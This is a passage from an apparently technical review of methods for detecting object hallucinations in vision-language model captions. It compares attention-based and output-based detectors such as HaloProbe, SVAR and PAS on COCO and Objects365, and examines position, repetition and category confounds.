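| Early, first mention | 0.34 | 0.34 |
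| Early, repeated | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Late, first mention | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Late, repeated | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All early words | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| All late words | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| All words | 0.26 | 0.16 |

In the bottom row, correct words appear to get much more attention than hallucinated words, but within the early and late groups they get slightly less. There is no difference in the first four rows.

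The confounders in *HaloProbe* are position and repetition, not category, so the study doesn't show that COCO's skew misleads detectors. But the effects of position and category may be connected, because captions tend to mention people early and furniture late. Comparing words at the same position would remove some of the effect of category, but nobody has checked how much.

The paradox also affects how to read Wang and colleagues' finding of equal average attention in later layers, because averages can hide a difference as well as create one. Zohrabi and colleagues found that hallucinated first mentions sometimes got more attention than correct ones in the last ten layers.

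### What the HaloProbe detector learns

Zohrabi and colleagues built a detector that handles position and repetition separately. One network, $f$, estimates whether a word is correct from the model's attention and output scores, along with the word's position and repetition. They balanced its training data so that correct and hallucinated words were equally common at each combination of position and repetition. A second network, $g$, estimates the probability that a word is correct from its position and repetition alone, using the natural proportions. The detector combines the two:

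$$p(\text{correct})=\frac{fg}{fg+(1-f)(1-g)}$$

If $f$ is 0.6, a word has a 0.6 probability of being correct at a position where half of all mentions are correct, and a 0.97 probability at a position where 95% are.

The table shows how well the detector works for LLaVA-1.5-7B when the researchers replace some of its inputs with random noise.

| Inputs kept | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 50.1% |
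| Position and repetition | 83.9% | 81.7% |
| Attention and output scores | 88.1% | 92.1% |
| All | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The detector receives 4,096 attention values for each word, covering every attention head in every layer. The AUROC figures show that these detailed attention patterns are informative even though average attention is not. Accuracy is a poor measure because most mentions are correct, so a detector that never flags anything scores over 84%.

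Those values could also reveal which object the word names. Zohrabi and colleagues trained and tested the detector on random COCO images, so the same categories appear in both sets. They balanced the data for position and repetition but not for category. The same method could be used to balance for category, at least for common objects, but it would be difficult for a category with only a handful of hallucinated mentions.

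In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described three laptops on a kitchen counter, then mentioned two keyboards, a mouse, a bowl, a cup and a bottle. In another, it added a bowl, a cup, a spoon, a chair and a vase to a caption about a wedding-style tiered cake. GPT-5 edited out the words that the detector marked as suspect, which removed all of these extra objects from both captions. A detector that had only learned to distrust bowls and cups near the end of a caption could have led to many of the same edits.

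Zohrabi and colleagues ran a difficult test for position, using hallucinated words from early in the captions and correct words from late in them, the reverse of the usual pattern. The detector trained on balanced data was 62.3% accurate, compared with 52.7% for one trained in the ordinary way, but it still did far worse than on ordinary captions. An equivalent test for category would use correct mentions of dining tables and hallucinated mentions of zebras.

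### The same detection methods on COCO and Objects365

*Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* compares seven methods on captions from six models, using 5,000 COCO images and 5,000 Objects365 images. None of the methods trains a classifier on labelled mentions. The study scores only the first mention of each object, which removes the repetition problem that Zohrabi and colleagues found. The table gives each method's average AUROC, with a word's position in the caption as a baseline.

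| Method | What it measures | COCO | Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAR | Attention to the image | 81.3% | 70.1% |
| PAS | Attention to earlier words in the caption | 81.2% | 68.6% |
| GLSim | Similarity of the word to the image and the prompt | 79.5% | 71.4% |
| Internal Confidence | How strongly any part of the image predicts the word | 76.2% | 66.9% |
| Contextual Lens | Similarity of the word to the closest-matching part of the image | 73.2% | 61.8% |
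| Entropy | Uncertainty about the next word | 71.9% | 64.4% |
| Negative log-likelihood | How improbable the word was | 70.3% | 63.9% |
| Word position | How late the word appears | 79.7% | 66.0% |

On COCO, assuming that objects mentioned later are more likely to be hallucinated works better than five of the seven methods. All the methods do worse on Objects365, but their order is similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.79 between the two datasets for the seven methods. SVAR, PAS and GLSim take the top three places on both. The researchers chose some methods' settings separately for each dataset, so these results do not show that a detector tuned on COCO would work equally well on Objects365.

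The models hallucinated much more on Objects365, which Kaul and colleagues describe as rarely used to train vision-language models, and position became less informative.

| Model | Hallucination rate, COCO | Hallucination rate, Objects365 | AUROC of position, COCO | AUROC of position, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% | 39.2% | 83.4% | 72.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% | 36.8% | 83.2% | 72.1% |
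| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% | 34.4% | 88.5% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% | 43.7% | 73.9% | 56.8% |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% | 37.1% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 15.1% | 41.3% | 72.2% | 56.2% |

Gemma had the lowest hallucination rate on COCO but the second highest on Objects365, and Qwen3-VL went from third lowest to highest. The newer models' advantage may therefore be specific to COCO. However, if their captions are more detailed, their Objects365 rates could also be higher because they mention real objects that the labels omit.

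For Qwen3-VL and Gemma on Objects365, an object's position in the caption predicts hallucination only slightly better than guessing. SVAR still scores 71.5% on Qwen3-VL's captions, so for that model it must detect something besides position. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, SVAR seems to depend on position much more. The researchers removed the sentences before an object, or replaced them with neutral text of similar length, and compared the change in each method's score. Position explained about 93% of the change for SVAR and 98% for PAS, but 67% for GLSim and 20% for Contextual Lens.

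The researchers also replaced each photograph with a blank grey image while keeping the caption and its original labels. On LLaVA-1.5-13B's COCO captions, SVAR and PAS worked almost as well as before, while Internal Confidence and the two output-score methods fell to about chance or below. A blank image contains no evidence about the objects, so whatever SVAR and PAS still detect must come from the text.

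The researchers attribute this mainly to position, and another experiment supports this explanation. When they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B to describe the smallest and least obvious objects first, hallucinations appeared earlier. SVAR and PAS then did little better than guessing, even on objects that the model had also mentioned with the ordinary prompt. If these methods had relied mostly on object names, their performance should have dropped less, provided that the same categories were still hallucinated most often.

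That is some evidence against a large category shortcut in these two methods for this model, but it does not rule one out in the other methods or in trained detectors. The Objects365 results show that the order of the methods is not specific to COCO's photographs and eighty categories, but they do not rule out a shortcut either. Objects365 also includes people, tables and chairs, and the study reports AUROC across all categories together. A method that scored typical tables high and typical zebras low could do well on both datasets without distinguishing a real table from an invented one.
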